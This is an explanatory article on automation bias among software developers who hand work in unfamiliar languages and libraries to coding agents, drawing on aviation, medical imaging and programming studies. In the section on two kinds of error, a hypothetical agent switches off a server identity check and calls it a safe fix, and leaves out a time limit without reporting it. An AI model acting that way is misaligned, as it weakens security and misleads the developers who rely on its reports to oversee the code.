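# Automation bias among software developers who rely on AI agents in unfamiliar libraries and languages

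## Coding agents, unfamiliar code and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals and control rooms, where people monitor machines that are usually right. Programmers are now in the same position when they give whole tasks to coding agents. These AI systems plan a programming task, edit files, run commands and tests, and return finished changes for the programmer to accept or reject. Sometimes the agent has used a language or library the programmer doesn't know, so the programmer is responsible for code they have little basis for judging.

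A programming language, such as Python, JavaScript, Go or Rust, is a notation with strict rules for writing instructions to a computer. Most programs use libraries, which are ready-made code for recurring jobs such as fetching a web page or encrypting a password. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it makes available to other programs. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, but code that follows the rules can still do the wrong thing. Tests can catch some of these errors by running part of the program on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. In code review, a developer reads a proposed change before it is added to the program, and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections.

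### From the request to the finished change

Earlier AI programming tools suggested one or a few lines of code at a time. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls these tools copilots. A copilot completes the code at the cursor or answers questions in a chat window, and the developer accepts or rejects the suggestion, then writes what comes next.

A coding agent starts from a description of the goal. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, works. A program on the developer's machine combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request into a prompt, and sends it to a language model. The model returns either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the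 output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a closing message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for each request. The developer then has edited code on the disk and a short message about it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Even adding a "like" button to a web page, the example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, involves a round of reading, editing and testing before the agent returns the result to the user.

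As it works, the agent makes many small decisions that a copilot user would have faced one by one, such as which library to use, which of its functions to call and with what settings. The developer can watch and interrupt. The agent can also stop to ask for permission, but how often depends on a setting. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's manual mode the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In automatic mode, the default for terminal work in current versions, a classifier screens most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the developer.

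In April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues had twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot solve problems of the same type with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands. With the agent, task correctness rose by 35% on average and participants spent about half as much time. Much of the time saved came from the agent's ability to debug and set up complicated software environments without help. But participants wanted to understand the agent's output better, although nearly all of them had rated themselves intermediate or advanced in Python, the main language of the tasks. Newcomers have traditionally learned how a library behaves partly through debugging and set-up, so developers who delegate this work probably learn less about the library.

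Agents also produce more code to read. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents' fixes were consistently longer than the reference fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found that agents made larger contributions than people did. Between 22% and 29% of those projects showed traces of a coding agent by 21 February 2026.

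Surveys of individual developers give higher figures. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, covered more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 68% used agents daily and 90% at least weekly. Stack Overflow's respondents included students, researchers and executives, but this explains little of the gap, because only 40% of the developers among them reported daily use. The exact level is therefore uncertain.

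Developers surveyed for JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) estimated that, on average, agents had entirely written about 47% of their work code in the previous month. About 22% put the share above 80%. These are rough recollections. The averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and handwritten code add up to 112%, partly because respondents chose from broad ranges.

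According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the most common way of developing with AI was generating code in familiar areas, at 67%. That figure doesn't show how many of the same people also use agents in unfamiliar areas.

### What carries over to a new language or library

Much of an experienced programmer's knowledge carries over to a new language. Loops, functions and data structures work in broadly similar ways across most common languages, as do the methods for dividing a program into parts. The programmer also knows what the task is for and what a sensible result would look like. A Python developer can therefore usually follow the outline of a program in Go.

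A developer new to a language or library lacks local knowledge of its customary practices, default settings, typical failures and outdated functions. Functions in Go, for example, usually report failure by returning an error value that the calling code has to check. A reader used to Python, where an error normally halts the program unless some code catches it, may not notice that a check is missing. SQLite, a widely used database library, does not by default enforce the rules that stop one record from pointing to another that does not exist. In Go, two tasks that write to the same map (a table of keys and values) at the same moment can crash the program, often only under heavy use. Python's `utcnow`, which returns the current time without a time zone attached, still runs but has been deprecated (marked as a function to avoid) since 2023. Code with any of these faults can look ordinary to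 someone who reads it for its general logic.

Developers' existing knowledge can also mislead them. *It's Like Python But* (2018) borrows a distinction from the psychology of learning between positive transfer, when earlier learning helps with a new task, and negative transfer, when it interferes. According to *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023), Shrestha and colleagues looked for such interference in 450 Stack Overflow posts about 18 languages and in interviews with 16 professional programmers. Rust is a clear example because its rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data force newcomers to give up patterns that work well in other languages.

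*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) measured this more directly by asking participants to work out what deliberately disguised code did. Participants with more experience in a language tended to be more accurate in that language. Across languages, the relation was weak or even negative. For example, accuracy on JavaScript was 0.298 among participants with less Python experience and 0.244 among those with more. Yet people with mixed profiles did best, ahead of those with the most experience in both languages, so general skill can sometimes make up for a lack of experience in a language. These findings are correlations, and disguised code is harder than most code that reviewers see. Still, the findings are evidence against the assumption that a senior developer is a competent reviewer in every language.

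A developer fluent in Python can read every line of a program that uses an unfamiliar Python library and still not know whether a library function does what its name suggests or what happens when it fails. Because the code is easy to read, this gap in their knowledge may be harder to notice than it would be in an unfamiliar language.

### Two kinds of error, and several kinds of reliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. For programming, it helps to extend this definition to people who never looked for such information, since a reviewer who does not know a library seldom has any available. The causes the report lists include a preference for mental shortcuts, missed signs of error and a belief that the system's judgement is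 better than one's own. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how much people must account for their decisions.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that downloads exchange rates with Requests, a Python library for fetching data from the web. Unless the calling code sets a time limit, Requests can wait indefinitely for a server that has stopped answering. The agent leaves the limit out, the tests pass because the test server answers at once, and the agent's closing message mentions no problem. The developer assumes there is none and approves the code. The missing time limit is a silent defect, a fault in code that runs and passes the available checks.

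A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it. Suppose the download fails because Requests cannot confirm the server's identity. The agent switches off the identity check and calls this a safe fix. The error disappears, but each run now prints a warning about an unverified request. A developer who has that warning on the screen and accepts the change on the agent's word has made a commission error. Commission and omission errors overlap more for coding agents than for a cockpit alarm, because the agent both writes the code and reports on it. They differ in whether the developer followed a recommendation against available evidence or missed something because the automation did not report it.

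A complacent developer checks automation less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a developer who skims the fortieth change because the previous thirty-nine were fine is complacent if the agent gets one change in ten wrong and the faults are serious. Light checking is not complacent when faults are rare and easy to fix.

Deference means accepting the agent's output on its authority rather than on one's own assessment. The term is broader than automation bias and does not imply that the developer was wrong to accept the output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with developers, describes a pattern of trust by necessity, in which developers defer because they lack the knowledge to check. Deference becomes wholesale reliance when it extends to a whole project and the developer cannot judge any substantial part of the code.

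The standard for judging developers' use of agents is appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual terms from automation research, misuse for relying too much and disuse for relying too little, and notes that false alarms often cause disuse. A newcomer to Rust who rejects every change the agent produces, including the sound ones, shows no automation bias but still does not rely on the agent appropriately.

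### What an approval reveals

When a developer approves an agent's 200-line change in Go, the approval alone doesn't show whether she relied too much on the agent. She may know Go well and have traced each path through the code. If she knows no Go, she could still reasonably accept a change to a throwaway script when the agent has handled similar requests reliably and undoing the change takes a minute. Or the code may handle payments, and she may have approved it without knowing Go or reading a warning in the test output, after the agent gave a confident-sounding summary. The project's history records the same approval in all three cases. The outcome doesn't distinguish them reliably either, since the payment code may happen to be correct and a fault may have survived the careful reading.

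A developer's stated confidence does not show that they have assessed an agent's code, and neither does visible activity. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and some had run checks too general to expose the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the replies amounted to "yes", "no" or a request to fix what had not worked.

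A developer may also review an agent's code carefully but approve its actions casually. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about accepting code an agent had written and permitting actions it asked to take, such as running a command or reading a file. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative, and the 61% figure does not measure bias, because it can be sensible to approve a command that only lists the files in a folder without close review.

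Developers tend to trust AI output conditionally. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of some 14,300 respondents said they trust it when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Developers using an unfamiliar library can't easily verify the output, and the survey answer does not show what the 48% do then. To identify bias, researchers need to know what evidence a person had and what that person, or a comparable one, would have decided without the automation, both of which laboratory experiments can control.

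## What experiments on automation bias found

Many of the experiments that shaped research on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits, with a computer that was usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Participants without the computer outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment of the same design in more detail, and its fuller results are less one-sided.

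### A cockpit aid that sometimes failed

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and displayed the action to take. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct.

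The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while participants without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the extra omission errors came from having the aid. On six other events, the aid displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Participants made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Only one participant followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

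On the 88 events that the aid got right, the group with the aid responded correctly to 83 and the group without it to 72. Over all 100 events the scores were 88.7 and 83.7, so the aid improved the total. But the group with the aid also had instruments that were never wrong, which they could have used to correct all 12 of the aid's failures. They corrected some of these but made about as many mistakes on the other events, so their score almost exactly matched the aid's own success rate of 88%.

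Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors, because participants thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Surveys of how much developers trust AI output may therefore miss those who have stopped checking it.

Professionals made mistakes similar to those of students earning course credit, who have little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator, and every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

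### A second person and a warning

Airlines rely on a second crew member to catch what the first misses, much as software teams rely on code review. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias and found no significant benefit. In the version that Skitka describes, 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot in each pair handled the joystick and buttons. The copilot helped watch the gauges and map, and also worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either measure.

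Skitka had suggested beforehand that two people might each try less hard, as people in groups often do. The result fits that idea, but the copilots also had arithmetic to do, which may have distracted them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A code reviewer who has no other task might be more useful than these copilots were.

The same experiment varied the training. Some participants were told that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither being required to verify nor seeing the word helped. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These participants followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. This is probably because an instruction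 on the screen prompts a trained person to check, while nothing appears when the aid misses an event.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios in which the computer and the gauges disagreed. In one, an aircraft's computer reports a fire in the first engine, the gauges show the second engine failing, and the pilot has to choose which engine to shut down. The scenario gave a reliability figure for each source, between 50% and 90%.

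Under these conditions the bias disappeared. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that participants in the flight task had made commission errors because they didn't check the instruments, not because they checked and discounted them.

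In the car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated a need to stop the car or shut down the reactor, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students also tended to follow the source that indicated a need for action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. In the flight task, the aid always prompted action, while the gauges generally implied that none was needed. Some of the commission errors there may therefore have resulted more from a preference for action than from the instruction coming from a computer. Coding agents also nearly always propose doing something, so the same preference may explain why a developer accepts an unnecessary change.

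People at work rarely have both readings side by side with a reliability figure attached. In later experiments, participants had to call up the contradictory readings themselves. Some made wrong decisions because they checked too little, some because they discounted what they found, and some because they looked at the right reading without taking it in.

### How attention drifts away from reliable automation

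Research on complacency began separately, with studies of people who monitor automation over long periods. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any that the routine missed. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

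After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine varied in reliability. Consistency seems to have mattered as well as a high success rate, since some participants in the constant condition had a routine whose reliability was always low. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures efficiently in both conditions.

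In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where attention goes. A person with several jobs has too little attention for all of them and takes some away from the job that the automation seems to do well. Usually nothing bad happens, so the choice looks sound and the person checks even less next time. Much the same history can lead to two kinds of error when the automation fails. It may fail to raise an alarm, and the person misses the problem, which is an omission error. Or it may give wrong advice, and the person commits a commission error by following it after only a glance at the other instruments, or without consulting them at all.

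Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Some of their evidence came from aviation. Pilots with roughly 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups were complacent. In a simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device.

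Skitka's experiment supports a weaker claim than "cannot prevent," which is that training can reduce commission errors without eliminating them. Warning students about the two types of error cut commission errors by about a third, but the trained students still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

### When the output is hard to check

The attention account fits people doing several tasks at once, but automation bias also occurs in people with only one task, as a developer reading a single proposed change may have. The participants of Parasuraman and colleagues did well when they had a single task. However, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review of 40 studies, found automation bias in some single tasks. These were typically diagnostic tasks with high verification complexity, meaning that checking the automation's output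 took a lot of mental effort.

Seeing a gauge's needle enter the red zone takes little thought once a person is looking at it. Checking a diagnosis can take as much work as making one, because it means gathering the symptoms, recalling what could cause them and comparing the possible causes. Reviewing code that uses an unfamiliar library is closer to checking a diagnosis, since the reviewer has to look up how each function behaves before comparing that with the code.

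The evidence on difficulty is not consistent, however. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment with software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. As in the flight task, correct alerts greatly reduced the number of errors. But participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. The researchers had expected both mistakes to be more common in complex tasks and under interruption, but found no effect of either, possibly because prescribing tasks differ less from one another than monitoring a gauge differs from diagnosing a disease. The studies in Lyell and Coiera's review also varied in many ways besides difficulty, so the review shows that difficulty is associated with the bias, but not that it causes it.

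### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

When checking is hard, people's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they rely on automation. Lee and Moray (1994) studied this in a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could run three controllers automatically or by hand. As they worked, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. They generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when their self-confidence was higher. A statistical model combining these ratings with each operator's standing preferences accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

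The rule implies that two people who trust an agent equally will use it differently. A developer who trusts an agent moderately may still write her own Python because she trusts herself more. In Rust, which she doesn't know, the same trust is enough for her to hand over the work. That can be a good decision if she has judged both the agent's ability and her own about right.

In related experiments with the same plant, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and a fault affected their trust for several trials. A developer who relies on an agent for lack of an alternative could in principle still watch it closely, but this helps only if they would recognise a fault in unfamiliar code.

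Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. They argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely, so some trust is unavoidable. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, paper-mill operators in another example rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the controllers' benefit.

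Trust can fail to match a system's capabilities in several ways. Trust is well calibrated when its level corresponds to those capabilities. It has good resolution when it rises and falls as they differ, and it is specific when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. Someone who has watched an agent write good Python for months may have well-calibrated trust in its Python. If she trusts its Rust just as much, her trust lacks specificity, and her experience with Python won't correct that.

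Lee and Moray's operators always had the option of manual control. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, had argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that people become less able to use this option as automation improves. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, including monitoring and emergencies. Operators then get less practice at the work, though they need more skill than before on the rare occasions they have to take over. Bainbridge was writing about people who had once been able to do the job, whereas a developer who never learned Go would have to learn the language before taking manual control.

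### Wrong advice and readers of different experience

Medical studies can examine expertise more closely because doctors with different amounts of training can read the same images. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, in a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

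*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested a smaller group on finding aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Nine readers each read 20 cases twice, once with AI and once without. In some cases, the AI marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms. The table gives the share of correct mammogram ratings and, for brain scans with these false marks, the share that readers rated as unremarkable.

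| Reader's experience | Mammograms: suggestion right | Mammograms: suggestion wrong | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups of mammogram readers were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did better than the others but still misread more than half of the mammograms. The radiologists never read the images without a suggestion, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been hard for them anyway, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show exactly how much harm the wrong advice did. The system was also simulated and was wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases, which gave readers far more chances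 to err than an accurate product would.

The aneurysm study does include readings without AI, and its very experienced readers were no less likely to call the scans unremarkable when the AI had marked them. Enough experience may remove the effect, but each percentage rests on only 30 ratings, too few to rule out a modest effect among experts. The evidence is stronger for the inexperienced readers, because the number of scans they called unremarkable fell from 19 to 7.

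*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but half of the participants believed that it came from an AI system.

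Among the physicians with less task expertise, 41.7% misdiagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice and 17.3% got both right. Among the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both and 28.3% got both right. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor any other personal characteristic the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible to wrong advice. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so these figures too include some mistakes that people would have made alone.

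Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses or to those of the other physicians. A competent-looking answer from a colleague seems to have had much the same effect as one from an AI, which complicates the idea of a bias specific to automation. Gaube and colleagues suggest that an early answer steers people towards features that confirm it. In code review, the summary that comes with a change could do the same, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

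These results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible, but expertise clearly reduced the harm in the imaging studies. The monitoring and imaging results may differ because the tasks demand different things. Monitoring mainly requires looking at the right moment, and knowledge adds little because almost anyone can tell that a needle is in the red. A mammogram stays in front of the reader the whole time, and how well the reader can interpret it depends on knowledge. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of task. If it is right, knowing a language well should help a code reviewer considerably, but only with the changes she reads.

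### Knowing about AI and knowing the task

Developers who use coding agents usually know a good deal about AI, which is different from knowing the library. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied knowledge of AI in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from either an AI or a human aid. The researchers compared participants by their background in AI, a measure that covered knowledge, familiarity and experience.

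Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be.

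The experiment measured knowledge of AI, not of programming languages, and its participants were members of the public with no special skill at the task. This curve therefore doesn't support predicting that a developer with a week of Go is more at risk than one with none. A developer can know AI well, including how agents tend to fail, and still be unable to tell whether a particular call to a database library is safe.

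*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The Academy participants had better-calibrated views of AI and were less susceptible to automation bias, which the paper attributes to training in decision-making and in AI. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because the two groups differ in many other ways, such as how the Academy participants were selected. It is still evidence against assuming that a rate of automation bias measured in the general public applies to every profession.

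### Trials with language models

The aids in most of these experiments gave an alert, a category or a mark on an image. A language model also gives reasons in fluent prose and answers follow-up questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that such assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves and so makes automation bias more likely. The review found no study that had tested this directly. A direct test would need to present the same wrong advice in both a fluent and a bare form.

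There is some evidence that people show automation bias with language models, whether or not the models' prose causes it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study in which Ong and colleagues had clinicians work on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, the clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one or kept a wrong answer they already had. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

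The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study, by contrast, were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. This is compatible with the findings of Ong and colleagues, who compared work with and without AI. A doctor could be surer of every answer after talking to a chatbot and still be less sure of the wrong ones than of the right ones. But doubt often makes people look again or ask a colleague, and if talking to a model raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, fewer people will do so.

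How researchers count errors also affects how much bias they find. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents (doctors in specialist training) assessed breast images with estimates from a language model. The researchers recorded automation bias whenever a resident's category or recommendation matched the model's wrong suggestion. This rule counts a resident as biased even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Such overcounting increases when participants know less, because they make more mistakes of their own, and some of those will match the model's.

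### From gauges and X-rays to code

In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds, but a proposed code change can stay open until someone is ready to read it. The reviewer can also reread a function, run it on other inputs, look up the library's documentation, or undo the change later. Misses caused by haste or by operating a joystick at the same time should therefore be less common in code review. A developer who supervises several agents at once loses some of this advantage, and her work starts to resemble the divided-attention tasks that Parasuraman and colleagues studied.

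Running a program is a weaker check than reading a gauge, however. The gauges in the flight task were always right, and every participant could read them. A successful run shows only that the program worked on the inputs the developer tried. It would not reveal the missing time limit in the Requests example unless she tried a server that never responds, and someone new to the library may not know that this matters. A visible failure is much closer to a gauge showing a problem, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily noticed such failures.

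Silent defects also weaken the protection that varying reliability gave Parasuraman and colleagues' participants. A coding agent's reliability probably does vary, for instance between a popular library and an obscure one, but a developer can only become more watchful in response to failures she sees. If the agent's defects in the obscure library are mostly silent, the agent will seem to her almost never to fail, which is when attention drifts.

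The percentages don't transfer to software. The cockpit aid failed on 12% of events, Gaube's advice was wrong in a quarter of cases, and Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later ones. Researchers set these rates partly to have enough errors to study. Each case also called for one judgement, such as a diagnosis or a button press, whereas an agent's change contains many small decisions, and a developer can accept one of them without noticing there was a decision to make. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also cites research by Heudel and colleagues in which automation bias was especially strong in ambiguous cases, under time pressure, and with interfaces that encourage acceptance by default. Developers can face all of these conditions, but experiments with programmers are needed to measure how strongly each one affects them.

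The choice of participants limits how well these findings apply to developers more than the numbers do. The emergency physicians in Gaube's study are a reasonable stand-in for a Python developer who reviews Go, since they knew the general subject but lacked specialist training. None of the experiments included a counterpart to a developer who can't follow the code at all, such as a person without medical training judging an AI's reading of a mammogram. Lyell and Coiera restricted their review to studies whose participants could verify the automation's output and do the task by hand. That restriction makes sense for research on bias, since people can only neglect checks they are able to make. It also means that decades of experiments contain little evidence about people who must trust automation because they can't check it, including whether they gain anything from being more vigilant.

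## How developers defer to agents in unfamiliar libraries and languages

In July and August 2025, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The term "trust by necessity" comes from their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Eleven of the 17 had programmed for more than ten years, including the two who described this kind of trust most plainly.

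### Trust by necessity

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, so most of their checking came after it had finished. Reading all the code was slow, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers relied on instead:

- The agent's plan is a faithful guide to what it actually did.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary will reveal any problems.
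- It is reasonable to trust the agent when the subject is new to the developer.

Trusting an agent because the subject is unfamiliar does nothing to check its work, whereas reading its plan, looking at a test result or skimming the code provides at least a weak check.

One developer said that agents sometimes used a library she did not know in a particular way, and that "I usually will have to trust the model." But she questioned agents closely about program design, asking, for instance, why a program needed two classes (units that group data with the functions that use it) or why the folders had a certain layout. She had the general programming knowledge that those questions require. Her deference seems to have been limited to the details of libraries she had never used.

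Another developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he said. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". A third interviewee also read every line on serious projects, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. The Go developer could tell from reading only that the code resembled sensible code, and from running it that the feature worked in the cases he tried. He could still have overlooked problems such as a missing error check. If a study measured only how much code people read, the two men would appear equally careful.

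Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in such accounts, but that reading may be too strong for these two. The Go developer did look for evidence, and nothing he said suggests that the code was faulty. The developer with the unfamiliar library could perhaps have checked its documentation if she had had more time. But she didn't say how long that would have taken or how much harm a mistake could have done. Both developers did defer, since they accepted code they lacked the knowledge to judge.

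The researchers initially disagreed about whether the four rules of thumb were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. After reexamining developers' motives, they described the rules as imperfect but necessary shortcuts to a good-enough review. That explains why developers use the rules, but interviews alone can't establish that the reviews were good enough.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common this trust is, either. The paper doesn't report how many participants described it. The interview guide has no question about unfamiliar languages or libraries, so some developers may have deferred similarly without mentioning it. Twelve participants worked at the researchers' company, partly because developers elsewhere were wary of discussing confidential work. On production software, participants usually gave agents only small tasks. The paper says deference can extend to an entire project, but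 its example is the Go developer, who described a single feature. Nobody watched these developers review code in languages they knew well, so it's unclear how much of their trust came from unfamiliarity and how much from habit.

### Very familiar and very unfamiliar tasks

Developers may not simply trust AI more when they know less. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people 25 minutes for a programming task. Some used Python to manage GitHub projects through its API, and others connected a Java program to a database and answered business questions from the data. Sixty-two could use any AI tools, while the other 14, who had rarely or never programmed with AI, worked without it. Most participants came from university courses. Three quarters had done an internship or worked in industry, but the researchers describe the group as early-career developers.

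Participants were more likely to accept AI suggestions when a task seemed very familiar or very unfamiliar. They were more doubtful of suggestions for tasks they knew but weren't fluent in, such as setting up a database connection. One of them searched Google to confirm a link from ChatGPT that was correct.

A plausible explanation is that developers who know a task well can often see that a suggestion is right, while those who know nothing about it have no expectations that would lead them to doubt it. Developers in between know enough to have doubts and look for a second source. If so, experts accept code because they have assessed it, and novices accept it because they defer to the agent. The result doesn't conflict with the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, which concerned background in AI, not knowledge of the task.

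The familiarity finding comes from interviews with 14 volunteers. Wu, Li and colleagues asked all participants about their prior knowledge and had recordings of their screens, but they don't report acceptance rates by level of familiarity. Most participants with AI used ChatGPT rather than a coding agent. They generally had to copy the code into their own files, which gave them a chance to consider it first. An agent's user may not have that chance.

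The study's other data suggest that participants often didn't use that moment to read. They divided their own recordings into segments and labelled what they were doing in each. The share labelled as reading and comprehension was about 15 percentage points lower among participants with AI, and the share labelled as running code was about 10 points higher. In the Python task, these participants often pasted in generated code, ran it, and moved on if it worked. Thirty-two participants, all of them using AI, finished every part of their task, but only ten got every part right. The short time limit encouraged speed, and the two groups differed in more than their use of AI, so the tools don't fully explain these differences.

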